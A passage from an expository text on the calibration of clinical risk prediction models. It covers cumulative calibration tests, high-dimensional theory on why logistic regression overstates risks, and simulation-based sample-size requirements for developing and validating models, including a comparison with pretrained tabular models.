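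Sadatsafavi and Petkau improved this test by splitting it into two parts. One part tests whether the final total is too far from 0, which checks calibration-in-the-large. The other measures how far the path strays from a straight line between its start and its end. The two results are independent if the predictions are right, so the researchers could combine the two p-values into a single test, which they call the bridge test.

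In their simulations, with 100 to 1,000 cases, the bridge test detected miscalibration more often than the test based on the largest distance, except when only the average risk was wrong. Testing whether the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1 was even more powerful when the errors followed a straight line on the logit scale, but it could be weak when they were curved. Both cumulative tests raised slightly fewer false alarms than intended in small samples.

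The bridge test does not reject B with 1,000 cases either. B's errors change direction from one level to the next, so they keep cancelling in the running total, which never moves more than 16 events from 0 and ends at exactly 0. The combined p-value is about 0.33. With the same event rates, the test would reject B only with about 1,800 cases or more. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test on five groups easily rejects B with 1,000 cases, but only because those groups match the five values that B predicts.

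## Theory for models with many predictors: why fitted risks come out too extreme

The calibration slope, the Brier score and the decile plot apply to any predictions. When the predictions come from a logistic regression, we can also use theory to work out in advance which way they are likely to be wrong. The four-predictor model in the opening section gave predictions that were too extreme, probably because it was fitted to only 100 simulated patients. But a model fitted to thousands of cases has the same fault if it has hundreds of predictors, even when its form is exactly right.

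### Why maximum likelihood overstates effects

Software normally fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, which chooses the coefficients with the highest log-likelihood on the development data. With few cases, the estimated logits tend to be too far from 0. Suppose ten patients each have a true risk of 75%, or a logit of 1.10. If nine of them have the event, the estimated logit is 2.20, which is 1.10 too high. If six have it, the estimate is 0.41, which is only 0.69 too low. If all ten have it, which happens about one time in 18, the estimate is infinite. Errors in the logit are therefore larger away from a risk of 50% than towards it. With thousands of such patients, both kinds of error would be small and nearly equal.

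A model with many predictors has many coefficients to estimate, so even a large dataset has only a few cases for each one. The model can also combine its predictors to fit chance patterns, so it separates the development cases with the event from those without it better than the true coefficients would. The outcomes then look more predictable than they are, and the coefficients that maximize the log-likelihood are too large.

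In the worst case, some combination of predictors separates the two groups perfectly. Doubling all the coefficients then always improves the fit, so they grow without limit and every predicted risk on the development data approaches 0% or 100%. According to *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018), this is almost certain to happen in a large dataset with more than half as many predictors as observations, even if the predictors are unrelated to the outcome. If they do have effects, it happens with fewer predictors.

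Yadlowsky (2022), in *Explaining Practical Differences Between Treatment Effect Estimators with High Dimensional Asymptotics*, points out that overfitting makes the coefficients of a linear model noisier but leaves them right on average. In logistic regression, overfitting makes the coefficients both noisier and biased.

### Two ways for a sample to grow

In this section, n is the number of cases and p is the number of predictors, not a predicted risk. Textbook theory keeps p fixed while n grows without limit. So does the number of cases per predictor, so the estimates converge to the true coefficients.

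In the proportional regime, n and p grow together and the ratio p/n stays the same. Going from 400 cases and 80 predictors to 4,000 cases and 800 predictors adds data but leaves five cases per predictor, and the bias does not go away. The variance of the true logits also stays fixed, because otherwise the true risks would all approach 0% or 100% as predictors were added.

A real study has one n and one p, so both theories only approximate it, and the better theory is the one that approximates it more closely. Sur and Candès set out to disprove the common teaching that the textbook theory is reasonably safe with five or ten cases per predictor.

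### Inflated coefficients with 4,000 cases

Sur and Candès simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent, normally distributed predictors. The true logits had a variance of 5, so about 95% of the true risks lay between 1% and 99%. In one simulation they drew the true coefficients at random, and the maximum likelihood estimates were scattered around 1.499 times the true values.

Their theory had predicted this factor. It consists of three equations whose solution depends only on p/n and the variance of the true logits, so you don't need to know the individual coefficients.

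In another simulation, half the predictors had no effect. Across 10,000 repetitions, their estimated coefficients averaged about 0, with a standard deviation of about 4.75. The textbook formula gives 2.66 and the new theory gives 4.744. These numbers are large because each predictor had a variance of only 1/4,000. The usual likelihood-ratio test gave a predictor with no effect a p-value below 5% in 10.8% of repetitions, so a researcher who chose predictors this way would keep about twice as many useless ones as intended.

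With ten cases per predictor and the same variance of the true logits, the predicted inflation is 1.168. Simulations with 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 cases gave 1.170, 1.169 and 1.168. The theory is therefore accurate at sample sizes found in real studies.

### From the coefficients to the calibration slope

Sur and Candès did not calculate a calibration slope. The following approximation derives one from their results for 4,000 cases and 800 predictors.

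A new case's predicted logit contains the true logit multiplied by 1.499, plus noise from the errors in 800 coefficients. Yadlowsky, Yun and colleagues (2021), in *SLOE*, give the formula for its variance, which here is

1.499² × 5 + 0.2 × 4.75² ≈ 11.2 + 4.5 = 15.7.

The true logits have a variance of only 5. The noise is unrelated to the true logit, so the covariance between true and predicted logits is 1.499 × 5 ≈ 7.5. The best straight-line estimate of the true logit is therefore the predicted logit multiplied by 7.5/15.7, or about 0.48.

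The calibration slope is lower than 0.48, the slope of this line, because cases with the same predicted logit have different true logits. The true logits have a variance of about 1.43 around the line, or a standard deviation of 1.2. Cases with a predicted risk of 90%, a logit of 2.20, have an average true logit of about 1.05, which corresponds to a risk of 74%. But their average true risk, which determines the event rate, is only 69%. Risk changes more slowly with the logit as it approaches 100%, so true logits below the average lower the risk more than those equally far above it raise it. This effect pulls event rates towards 50%. A standard approximation accounts for it by dividing 0.48 by √(1 + π × 1.43/8) = 1.25, which gives a calibration slope of about 0.38.

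The slope is below 1/1.499, or 0.67, because dividing every coefficient by 1.499 makes the coefficients right on average but leaves the noise in place. The highest predicted logits belong disproportionately to cases whose noise was positive, so even after the division the predictions would be too extreme, with a slope of about 0.57.

Yadlowsky reports the same distinction in studies that estimate a treatment's average effect. Recalibrating a logistic regression makes its predicted risks match event rates but leaves its coefficients biased. Dividing the coefficients by the inflation factor corrects that bias, so the right correction depends on whether one wants to predict risks or estimate effects.

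The same calculation for ten cases per predictor gives a milder result.

| | 10 cases per predictor | 5 cases per predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation of the coefficients | 1.17 | 1.50 |
| Variance of the true logits | 5 | 5 |
| Variance of the predicted logits | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| Correlation of true and predicted logits | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Calibration slope on new cases | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Event rate where the model predicts 90% | 81% | 69% |
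| Event rate where the model predicts 99% | 96% | 85% |

With five cases per predictor, about a quarter of new cases would get a predicted risk below 1% or above 99%, but only 4% have a true risk that extreme.

Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. Yadlowsky and colleagues fitted a model to simulated data of the same size and found it over-confident. It still classified 70% of new cases correctly, when the best possible figure was 77%.

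Their method, SLOE, estimates the inflation from the development data. It approximates the logit each case would have received from a model fitted without that case, then uses the variance of these logits to solve the three equations. On a heart disease dataset with 136 training cases and 20 predictors, they estimated an inflation of 1.40. For one patient outside the training data, the standard 90% confidence interval for the risk lay entirely above 99.8%, yet the patient did not have heart disease. One patient is weak evidence, but this is the kind of error to expect when logits are 40% too large.

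### Over-confidence as a theorem

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is over-confident, meaning its predictions are too extreme on both sides of 50%, even when cases far outnumber predictors. Many machine learning researchers had attributed over-confidence to models with more parameters than cases, such as large neural networks.

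The theorem applies to a logistic regression with independent, normally distributed predictors, no intercept and no penalty on the size of the coefficients, when the outcomes really follow a logistic model. In the limit where n and p grow in proportion, and provided p/n is below some threshold, the model is over-confident at every predicted risk except 50%. When p/n is small, the gap between the predicted risk and the event rate is roughly p/n times a constant that depends on the predicted risk and the variance of the true logits. Doubling the number of cases therefore roughly halves the gap. The approximate figures in the table roughly fit this pattern. At a predicted risk of 90%, the gap is 9 or 10 points when p/n is 0.1 and about 21 points when it is 0.2.

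Textbook theory, which assumes a fixed number of predictors and a very large sample, does not predict that fitted risks will be too extreme. Under those assumptions, the gap between predicted and actual risk at a given predicted risk is about as likely to be positive as negative. In the proportional regime, where the number of predictors grows in proportion to the sample size, the gap has a consistent direction because the small biases in many coefficients add up.

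Bai and colleagues checked the theorem in simulations with 100 predictors and between 4 and 100 cases per predictor. The average calibration curves almost coincided with the theoretical ones. They also showed that a correctly specified model can be under-confident if a different curve converts the sum of the predictors into a risk. In their example this happened only for predicted risks between 50% and 51%, so it has little practical importance.

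### What a penalty changes

These results apply to models fitted without regularization, that is, without a penalty for large coefficients. The most common penalty, called L2 or ridge, subtracts a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients from the log-likelihood, which shrinks the coefficients towards 0 and makes the predictions less extreme. Bai and colleagues note that a penalty generally improves calibration unless it makes the pattern of the coefficients much less similar to the true one.

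A penalty that is too strong causes the opposite error, under-confidence. *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification* (Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) derives formulas for the calibration of penalized logistic regression in the proportional regime, where over-confidence turns into under-confidence as the penalty grows. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) reports the same pattern in simulations with a single predictor, where a weak penalty leads to overfitting and a strong one to underfitting.

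Researchers usually choose the strength of the penalty by trying several values on held-out cases. Clarté and colleagues compared two criteria, the log-likelihood and the share of cases classified correctly. The resulting models were almost equally accurate, but in most settings the log-likelihood led to much less over-confidence, so the predicted risks were less extreme. With few cases per predictor it led to slight under-confidence, and with many cases and noisy outcomes the share classified correctly gave better calibration.

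### Right on average and wrong for individuals

The recalibration regression can correct a slope of 0.38 by multiplying every logit by 0.38, but the noise in the coefficients remains. In the example with 800 predictors, cases with an original prediction of 90% have an average true risk of 69%, and the middle 95% of their true risks run from about 21% to 97%. A recalibrated model would give all of them a risk of about 69%, which is right on average but badly wrong for many of them.

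Clarté and colleagues calculated this spread exactly for a related model. They compared the risks from a logistic regression with the true risks and with those from the optimal Bayesian method, which averages over all possible coefficients, weighted by their plausibility given the data. They proved that the Bayesian predictions are perfectly calibrated in the limit, but true risks still varied widely among cases with the same Bayesian prediction, because a limited dataset does not determine the coefficients exactly. In one setting with ten cases per predictor, the Bayesian method misclassified 17.3% of cases, compared with 14.8% when the true coefficients were known.

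Unpenalized logistic regression misclassified 17.4% of cases there, almost the same share as the Bayesian method, but it was over-confident. Among cases with the same logistic prediction, the Bayesian predictions differed much less than the true risks did. Much of the remaining error was therefore due to the limited data, and no other analysis of them could have removed it. Clarté and colleagues call calibration "only a very partial fix" for this reason.

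### Angular calibration and Platt scaling

*Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (Li and Sur, 2025) shows how to find the best possible recalibration of a given model's predictions from the angle between the fitted and true coefficients. If each set of coefficients is pictured as an arrow in p-dimensional space, the angle measures how far the fitted arrow points away from the true one. After an adjustment for correlated predictors, the cosine of this angle is the correlation between the predicted and true logits. In the example with 800 predictors, the correlation is 0.84, which corresponds to an angle of about 32 degrees.

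Their method, angular calibration, uses the same two steps as the approximation above. It shrinks the predicted logit in proportion to the cosine of the angle, then averages the risk over normally distributed noise whose size is proportional to the sine. A larger angle means more shrinkage and more noise. At 90 degrees the fitted coefficients contain no information, and every case gets the average risk.

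Li and Sur proved that the result is calibrated in the proportional regime, including for penalized models. They also proved that no other function of the model's predicted logit has a better expected Brier or logarithmic score.

Platt scaling uses only held-out cases, not the angle. Li and Sur showed that if the true risks follow a probit curve, an S-shaped curve very similar to the logistic one, Platt scaling still converges to the angular correction as the held-out set grows. For the 800-predictor example, their formula gives a Platt slope of 0.38. In their own simulation, with 1,000 cases and 2,000 predictors, the formula gave a slope of 0.30 and an intercept of −0.16, while Platt scaling on a large held-out set gave 0.34 and −0.15. With only 100 held-out cases, Platt scaling failed to calibrate the model.

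Angular calibration needs few held-out cases, because formulas can estimate the angle from the development data. The held-out cases are used only to check whether the fitted coefficients point towards the true ones or away from them. In simulations, this check was wrong less than 1% of the time with 100 cases.

Its practical value is less certain. Li and Sur also tested it on predictors from real data, such as image features from a neural network, with simulated outcomes. For the image features, it reduced the expected calibration error from 0.124 to 0.020. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.056 with 100 held-out cases and 0.026 with 500. But the formula for the angle was unstable on real predictors, so they used the true angle, which is unknown in practice. The method also requires the covariances of the predictors and the exact curve that produces the true risks. If a few hundred cases can be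 held out, Platt scaling is the safer choice.

### Why the development data cannot reveal the problem

As noted earlier, a logistic regression without a penalty always has a calibration slope of 1 on its own development data. Park and Lee (2026), in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model*, describe how each case's outcome distorts its own prediction. In the proportional regime,

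logit on the development data = logit as a new case + λ × (outcome − predicted risk),

where the predicted risk is the one on the development data and λ is a positive number that is the same for every case. The fitting process therefore moves each case's prediction towards its own outcome.

In Sur and Candès's setting with ten cases per predictor, λ is 0.96. Including a patient in the development data then moves a predicted risk that would otherwise be 50% to about 60% if the patient has the event and about 40% if they do not. The predictions look more accurate in the development data than they would in new patients because each patient's own outcome influenced the fit.

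Many researchers try to correct for this with the bootstrap. They draw a sample of n cases with replacement from the development data, refit the model to it, and measure how much worse the refitted model performs on the original data than on its own sample. They repeat this many times and subtract the average difference from the original model's apparent performance.

Park and Lee proved that in the proportional regime this correction can stay biased however many bootstrap samples one draws. Each bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original cases, some of them several times, so the refitted model has fewer distinct cases per predictor than the original. The original data are not a fair test of the refitted model, because they include the cases used to fit it.

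The bias can be large. When predictors have almost no relationship with the outcome and p/n is small, the true calibration slope is close to 0, but the bootstrap estimate is about 0.5. The bootstrap correction also leaves about 29% of the overstatement of the c-statistic in place. Park and Lee calculated the bias for 38 more realistic combinations of event rate, strength of the predictors and p/n. The corrected c-statistic was too high in all of them, by up to 0.10.

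Cross-validation avoids this contamination because it tests each case with a model fitted to the other parts of the data. A smaller problem is that each model is fitted to fewer cases. When p/n is 0.2, ten-fold cross-validation estimates the performance of a model with p/n of 0.22, which is slightly worse.

Park and Lee instead reverse the distortion without refitting the model. They calculate λ from the predicted risks and p/n, subtract λ × (outcome − predicted risk) from each development case's logit, and compute the calibration slope, Brier score or c-statistic from the adjusted logits. Under their assumptions, the results converge to the model's true performance on new cases.

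### How far the assumptions reach

Most of the proofs assume normally distributed predictors, but medical predictors include yes-or-no variables and skewed laboratory values. Simulations suggest that this difference often matters little. Sur and Candès repeated their experiment with predictors that were 0, 1 or 2, like genetic variants, and again found an inflation of about 1.499. Li and Sur obtained similar results with two-valued predictors. Park and Lee proved that their correction still works when a fixed number of predictors have other distributions and the rest are normal.

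However, Park and Lee also proved that their estimates of the Brier score and the logarithmic score can stay biased when the predictors are scale mixtures. In such data, a random factor multiplies all of a case's values at once, so some cases are extreme on many predictors. These cases influence the fit more than others, so a single λ does not suit every case. Something similar may well occur in hospital data, where very ill patients have many abnormal measurements.

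The assumption that the model is correct is harder to defend. Clarté and colleagues generated outcomes from a probit curve and fitted a logistic regression. As the data grew, the calibration error at a predicted risk of 75% levelled off at about 0.1 percentage points. That is negligible, but the probit and logistic curves have almost the same shape. A missing interaction or curved effect could cause a much larger error.

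Bai and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 25,000 photographs of five kinds of object, with 3,072 predictors per photograph, and found that it was over-confident on new photographs. When they replaced the real labels with ones generated from the fitted model, so that the model's form was exactly right, the over-confidence was worse. In this case, then, a model with the wrong form was still over-confident, but less so than a correct one.

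The theory also assumes that the researchers chose the predictors without looking at the outcomes, and that new cases come from the same population as the development data. If researchers first search the data for promising predictors, the p/n of the final model understates the overfitting.

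## Simulation studies: how many cases are needed to build a model and to check it

Theory shows that overfitting depends on the number of cases per predictor and on the strength of the predictors, but its proofs describe very large studies with idealized data. Someone planning a real study wants to know how many patients to recruit. Statisticians mostly answer this by simulation. A typical simulation has five steps:

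1. Choose the true model, which means the predictors, their coefficients and the event rate. These also fix the c-statistic that the true risks would achieve.
2. Draw a development sample of n patients, calculate each patient's true risk and draw each outcome at random from it.
3. Fit a model to the sample.
4. Apply the model to a very large validation sample, often 100,000 patients from the same population, and measure its calibration slope.
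5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a thousand times or more.

The validation sample is so large that chance hardly affects the measured slope, so the slopes differ between repetitions because the development samples differ. To study validation sample size, researchers instead keep one model fixed and draw many small validation samples.

### A formula for the development sample

An old rule of thumb asked for ten events per predictor. In 2019 the statistician Richard Riley and several co-authors published a formula for the number of cases at which a logistic regression will have a chosen average calibration slope, S, in new patients:

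n = p / ((S − 1) · ln(1 − R²/S))

Here p is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept, and R² is the Cox–Snell R², a measure of how much the predictors improve the fit. Riley and his co-authors advise setting S to at least 0.9.

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of sample size requirements for developing risk prediction models*, trace the formula to an older approximation for the slope, S ≈ 1 − p/χ². Here χ² is twice the model's gain in log-likelihood on the development data over a model that gives everyone the same risk. A useless predictor raises χ² by about 1 by chance, so p/χ² is roughly the share of the apparent fit that is noise. The Cox–Snell R² on the development data is 1 − exp(−χ²/n). Overfitting inflates it to about R²/S, where R² is the value expected in new patients. Equating the two expressions gives χ² = −n · ln(1 − R²/S), and substituting this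 into the approximation for S gives the formula.

For 20 predictors, an R² of 0.1 and a target slope of 0.9, the required sample is n = 20/(0.1 × 0.1178), or about 1,700 cases, where 0.1178 is −ln(1 − 0.1/0.9). In a sample of that size, χ² would be about 200, and the 20 predictors would contribute about 20 of that, or a tenth, by chance. A target slope of 0.95 would raise the number of cases to about 3,600. If R² were 0.2, about 800 cases would be enough for a slope of 0.9.

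The event rate limits R², although it does not appear in the formula. The highest possible Cox–Snell R² is 0.75 when half the patients have the event, 0.48 when 10% do and only 0.11 when 1% do. An R² of 0.1 is ordinary for a common event, but would mean nearly perfect prediction when only 1% of patients have the event. Few papers report R², so researchers usually work it out from the event rate and c-statistic of earlier models.

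Riley's full method also requires enough patients to estimate the overall event rate precisely and to keep the model's apparent fit close to its real fit. The researcher uses the largest of the resulting sample sizes. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a foot ulcer model with three coefficients, an expected c-statistic of 0.77 and an event rate of 5.9%. The method requires 453 patients, of whom only 27 would have an ulcer.

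### Strong models need more cases than the formula gives

Pavlou and his co-authors tested the formula with 12 predictors, five of them related to the outcome. They varied the c-statistic from 0.65 to 0.90 and the event rate from 10% to 50%, and drew 2,000 development samples of the recommended size for each combination. The average slope was close to the target of 0.9 when the c-statistic was low, but was 0.82 or less when the c-statistic was 0.90. The sample needed to be at least 20% larger for a c-statistic of 0.8, 50% larger for 0.85 and twice as large for 0.9.

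For one published example with 24 predictors, an event rate of 17.4% and a c-statistic of 0.89, the formula gives 620 patients. Models built with that sample size had an average calibration slope of 0.80, and 52% of them had a slope below 0.8. An average slope of 0.9 required 1,310 patients. Correlated predictors and yes-or-no predictors gave almost the same results as independent, normally distributed ones when the event rate and c-statistic were the same.

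The formula fails because it assumes that p(1 − p), where p is now a patient's predicted risk, is similar for everyone. A strong model gives many patients risks near 0% or 100%, where p(1 − p) is close to 0, so those patients provide less information about the coefficients. To compensate, Pavlou, Omar and Ambler propose entering a lower c-statistic into the formula (*Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*). The table gives their results for ten predictors and an event rate of 10%.

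| True c-statistic | Cases from the formula | Median slope | Cases after the correction | Median slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1,880 | 0.895 | 2,070 | 0.906 |
| 0.80 | 760 | 0.874 | 960 | 0.900 |
| 0.85 | 520 | 0.851 | 740 | 0.893 |
| 0.90 | 360 | 0.803 | 590 | 0.881 |

The correction removes most of the error, but a wrong guess about the c-statistic can cause a larger one. If a researcher expects 0.80 and recruits 800 patients, but the predictors can only achieve 0.70, the average calibration slope will be about 0.79.

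Maarten van Smeden and others used simulations to derive a separate formula for the sample size needed to reach a chosen average distance between predicted and true risks. It doesn't account for the strength of the model and errs in the opposite direction. In the example with 24 predictors, the formula gives 800 as the number of patients needed to keep the average error to 5 percentage points, when 630 would be enough.

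### An average slope of 0.9 can hide bad models

A researcher builds one model from one sample, so a good average slope across thousands of simulated samples is little assurance if the slopes vary widely. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler therefore calculate the probability of acceptable performance, which they define for the slope as the chance that a single model's true slope lies between 0.85 and 1.15. With ten predictors, a c-statistic of 0.70 and an event rate of 10%, this probability rises with the number of development cases as follows.

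| Development cases | Average slope | Standard deviation of the slope | Chance of a slope from 0.85 to 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 38% |
| 1,500 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 72% |
| 3,000 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 85% |
| 4,000 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 93% |

With about 1,900 cases, the number that Riley's formula gives here, roughly three models in ten would fall outside the acceptable range.

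Small models do worst at their recommended sample sizes. When the researchers chose each sample so that the median slope was 0.9, the chance of an acceptable slope was about 80% with 20 predictors, 73% with 12 and only 54% with four. This may seem odd, because a model with few predictors overfits less. But the recommended sample is proportional to the number of predictors, and a small sample gives an erratic slope. An approximate formula for the variance of the slope is

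S²/(2φ(1 − φ)n·z²) + 2S²/(n − 2),

where φ is the event rate and z is the point below which a share of the standard normal distribution equal to the c-statistic lies (0.52 for a c-statistic of 0.70). The number of predictors appears only through S and n. With four predictors the recommended sample is about 750 cases, and the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.15. With 20 predictors it is about 3,760 cases, and the standard deviation is about 0.07.

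With four predictors, a researcher would need 2.7 times as many cases for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope as for a median slope of 0.9. With 18 or more predictors, the two targets require similar numbers of cases. The foot ulcer model has only three coefficients, so even a good average slope may leave a high chance of an unacceptable one. If its average slope is 0.9, the variance formula implies a standard deviation of about 0.18 with 453 patients, and only about an even chance of an acceptable slope.

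Pavlou and his co-authors acknowledge that the limits of 0.85 and 1.15 and the 80% target are arbitrary. But a researcher has to accept some risk of a bad model, and these calculations at least quantify that risk.

### Shrinkage helps least in small samples

When a model's predictions are too extreme, researchers can shrink its coefficients. The simplest method multiplies them all by one factor below 1 and then adjusts the intercept so that the average prediction equals the event rate. Researchers often estimate the factor with the bootstrap, by refitting the model to resampled data and averaging the refitted models' calibration slopes in the original data.

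The shrinkage factor is estimated from the same small sample as the coefficients, which can cause errors, as the approximation 1 − p/χ² shows. Suppose a model has five predictors and χ² would typically be 50, so the right factor is about 0.9. In a sample where the predictors look unusually strong, χ² might be 70. The coefficients are then much too large and need more shrinkage than usual, but the estimated factor is 0.93, which shrinks them less. In a sample where the predictors look weak, χ² might be 30, and the estimated factor of 0.83 shrinks coefficients that were already too small.

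In a 2020 simulation study by Van Calster and others, shrinkage brought the average calibration slope closer to 1 but made slopes vary more from one sample to the next, so it could fail in any single small dataset. Penalized regression has the same weakness, since the data also determine the strength of the penalty. In their 2019 overview, Van Calster and colleagues write that penalization is no "miracle solution" for small datasets, and that it is sometimes reasonable not to develop a model at all.

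Pavlou, Omar and Ambler measured how much shrinkage helps, again with a c-statistic of 0.70 and an event rate of 10%. They estimated each shrinkage factor from 200 bootstrap samples. After shrinkage, the median slope was close to 1 for every number of predictors. But with six predictors and the sample size for a median slope of 0.9, shrinkage raised the chance of an acceptable slope only from 60% to 65%. With fewer than ten predictors, that chance stayed below 80%. With ten predictors, shrinkage reduced the number of cases needed for an 80% chance from 2,460 to about 2,000.

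They also tried their method on the records of 16,679 patients who had heart valve surgery, 7% of whom died in hospital. For a model with 11 predictors and a c-statistic of 0.73, they estimated by simulation that they needed 2,250 patients for a median slope of 0.9 and 2,740 for an 80% chance of an acceptable slope. They drew 200 samples of each size, built a model on each sample and checked it on the remaining patients. The models met both targets almost exactly, although real predictors are not normally distributed. Shrinkage methods improved the chance of an acceptable slope here too. Pavlou and his co-authors advise choosing the sample size as if there will be no shrinkage, then using shrinkage anyway unless the model has very few predictors.

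### Do pretrained models need fewer patients?

A tabular foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. A researcher gives it the development data and the new patients' predictor values, and it outputs those patients' risks without estimating any coefficients. It might need fewer patients if it has already learned what typical data look like.

Ebrahim tested three of them, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, and registered the protocol on 8 October 2026, before the main run. The comparison method was Firth logistic regression with a corrected intercept (FLIC), which uses a mild penalty and makes the average prediction equal the event rate. The main simulation had eight predictors and used every combination of four shapes of the relationship between predictors and risk, event rates of 3%, 10% and 30%, and development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000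 patients. The true risks had a c-statistic of about 0.8. Ebrahim calculated the calibration slope by regressing the true risks on the logits of the predictions, which avoids the noise that yes-or-no outcomes would add.

Most models did not reliably meet Ebrahim's tolerances for weak calibration, even with 3,000 patients. The table gives the share of development samples of that size that produced a weakly calibrated model.

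| Event rate | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| 10% | 63–78% | 8–13% |
| 30% | 75–83% | 29–39% |

Riley's method would have given a sample size of between 323 and 1,845 patients in these scenarios. This is consistent with Ebrahim's results because an average slope of 0.9 is at the edge of Ebrahim's tolerance of 0.1, so many models built on samples of the recommended size must have slopes outside it.

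Any method would fail in some samples because the number of events varies by chance. With 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, a sample contains about 90 events, with a standard deviation of about 9. A model that matches the event rate of its own sample then has a calibration intercept with a standard error of about 0.11, so about one model in three will miss the tolerance of 0.1 on the intercept alone.

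The pretrained models did help with very small samples. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC had median slopes of 0.72 to 0.75, compared with 0.83 to 0.85 for TabICLv2. TabPFN-3.5 had median slopes above 1, from 1.02 to 1.19 across samples of 200 and 500. However, the integrated calibration index (ICI), which Ebrahim calculated from a smoothed curve of the true risks, improved by more than the preset margin only with 200 patients and a 3% event rate.

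A method counted as better only if the whole confidence interval lay beyond a wide margin, which for the ICI was 1 percentage point, or 0.3 points at the 3% event rate. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even predictions equal to the true risks counted only as equivalent to FLIC. Pretrained models rarely beat FLIC by these criteria, but they may still have had smaller advantages. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn designs, each pretrained model beat FLIC on the ICI by more than a percentage point in 25% to 38% of designs, mostly those with small samples and many predictors. None was worse than FLIC by that much in any design.

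TabICLv2's poor results seem to come largely from one setting, which divides every logit by 0.9 before converting it to a risk. This makes predictions more extreme, and the median calibration slope settled near 0.9 as samples grew. For a rare event nearly all the logits are negative, so dividing by 0.9 also lowers the average predicted risk. With 3,000 patients and a 3% event rate, the average prediction was about 2.4%. When Ebrahim changed the divisor to 1, the share of weakly calibrated samples at the 10% event rate rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

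### Chance in the check itself

A validation study has its own sampling error, even when the model is perfect. The simplest case is the O:E ratio. In a sample of n patients with event rate φ, the number of events has a standard deviation of √(nφ(1 − φ)). Dividing by the expected number, nφ, gives the approximate standard error of the logarithm of the ratio:

SE(ln O:E) = √((1 − φ)/(nφ))

With 100 events and an event rate of 10%, the standard error of the log observed-to-expected ratio is √(0.9/100) = 0.095. If the ratio is 1 in the study, its 95% confidence interval is exp(±1.96 × 0.095), or roughly 0.83 to 1.20. The study could not distinguish a model whose predicted risks are right on average from one whose risks are 15% too low. With 200 events the interval is 0.88 to 1.14, and narrowing it to about 10% either way takes about 380 events.

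The slope is harder to estimate. When the predictions are right, its standard error is approximately

SE(slope) = 1/√(Σ p(1 − p)(x − x̄)²),

where p is a patient's predicted risk, x is its logit and x̄ is the average logit, weighted by p(1 − p). Patients whose predictions are close to the average contribute almost nothing, so a model that gives everyone a similar risk needs an enormous validation sample. The variance formula from the development calculations also applies here. Pavlou, Omar and Ambler adapted it from *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models*, where it describes an estimated slope when the model is fixed and the validation sample varies. For a perfectly calibrated model with a c-statistic of 0.70 and an event rate of 10%, about 95% of estimated slopes lie between 0.71 and 1.29 with 100 events, and between 0.79 and 1.21 with 200.

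### From 100 events to a target for precision

For years the usual advice was to validate a model on at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without. This advice comes from a 2005 study by Yvonne Vergouwe and others, who asked how many patients are needed for a significance test to detect a given drop in a model's performance.

Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, reached a similar number with a different method. They applied six existing models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease or diabetes to the records of about 2 million British patients, and treated each model's performance in the full data as its true performance. They then drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events. The average calibration slope was within 2% of the true value with 50 events, and with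 100 events the bias in every measure was small compared with its standard error. They recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

A single estimate can still be unreliable when bias is low. In the same study, over 80% of the estimated c-statistics for QRISK2 for women were within 5% of the true value with 100 events. The calibration slope needed considerably more events, and the calibration curve needed more still. In the full data, the model overestimated the highest risks, and even samples with 1,000 events did not fully show the size of the overestimate.

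Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, used the width of confidence intervals to test rules that set a fixed number of events. They simulated perfectly calibrated models with different event rates and spreads of predicted logits. When the logits had a standard deviation of only 0.2, the confidence interval for the calibration slope was more than 1 wide on average, even with about 500 events, so no fixed number of events can suit every model.

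They also simulated validation studies of a real model for deep vein thrombosis, assuming that its predictions were right. The event rate was 22% and the model's c-statistic was about 0.82.

| Measure | Average interval width, 100 events | Average interval width, 200 events |
|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| O:E ratio | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Calibration slope | 0.46 | 0.33 |

A study that follows the 100-event rule would measure this model's ranking fairly well but its calibration badly. The estimated ICI averaged 2.0 percentage points with 100 events and 1.4 with 200, though the true value was 0. The ICI, like the expected calibration error, counts random variation as miscalibration.

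Snell and her co-authors propose choosing the confidence interval widths first, then calculating the sample size needed to achieve them. For the thrombosis model, an interval 0.1 wide for the c-statistic requires 85 events. An interval 0.2 wide requires 302 events for the logarithm of the O:E ratio and 531 events (2,430 patients) for the calibration slope. If the true slope were 0.8 instead of 1, 416 events would be enough, so assuming a slope of 1 is the cautious choice.

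Formulas can now replace most of the simulation. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, apply them to a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, with an event rate of 43% and a c-statistic of 0.77. An O:E interval 0.22 wide requires 423 patients, a c-statistic interval 0.1 wide requires 347, and a slope interval 0.3 wide requires 949. To meet all three targets, the study needs 949 patients, 408 with the event. The calculation also requires the expected distribution of the predictions, which they consider perhaps the hardest input to specify. Development studies only occasionally include a histogram of their predictions, though the covid-19 study did. If the validation patients are more alike than the development patients, the predictions are less spread out and the slope needs a larger sample.

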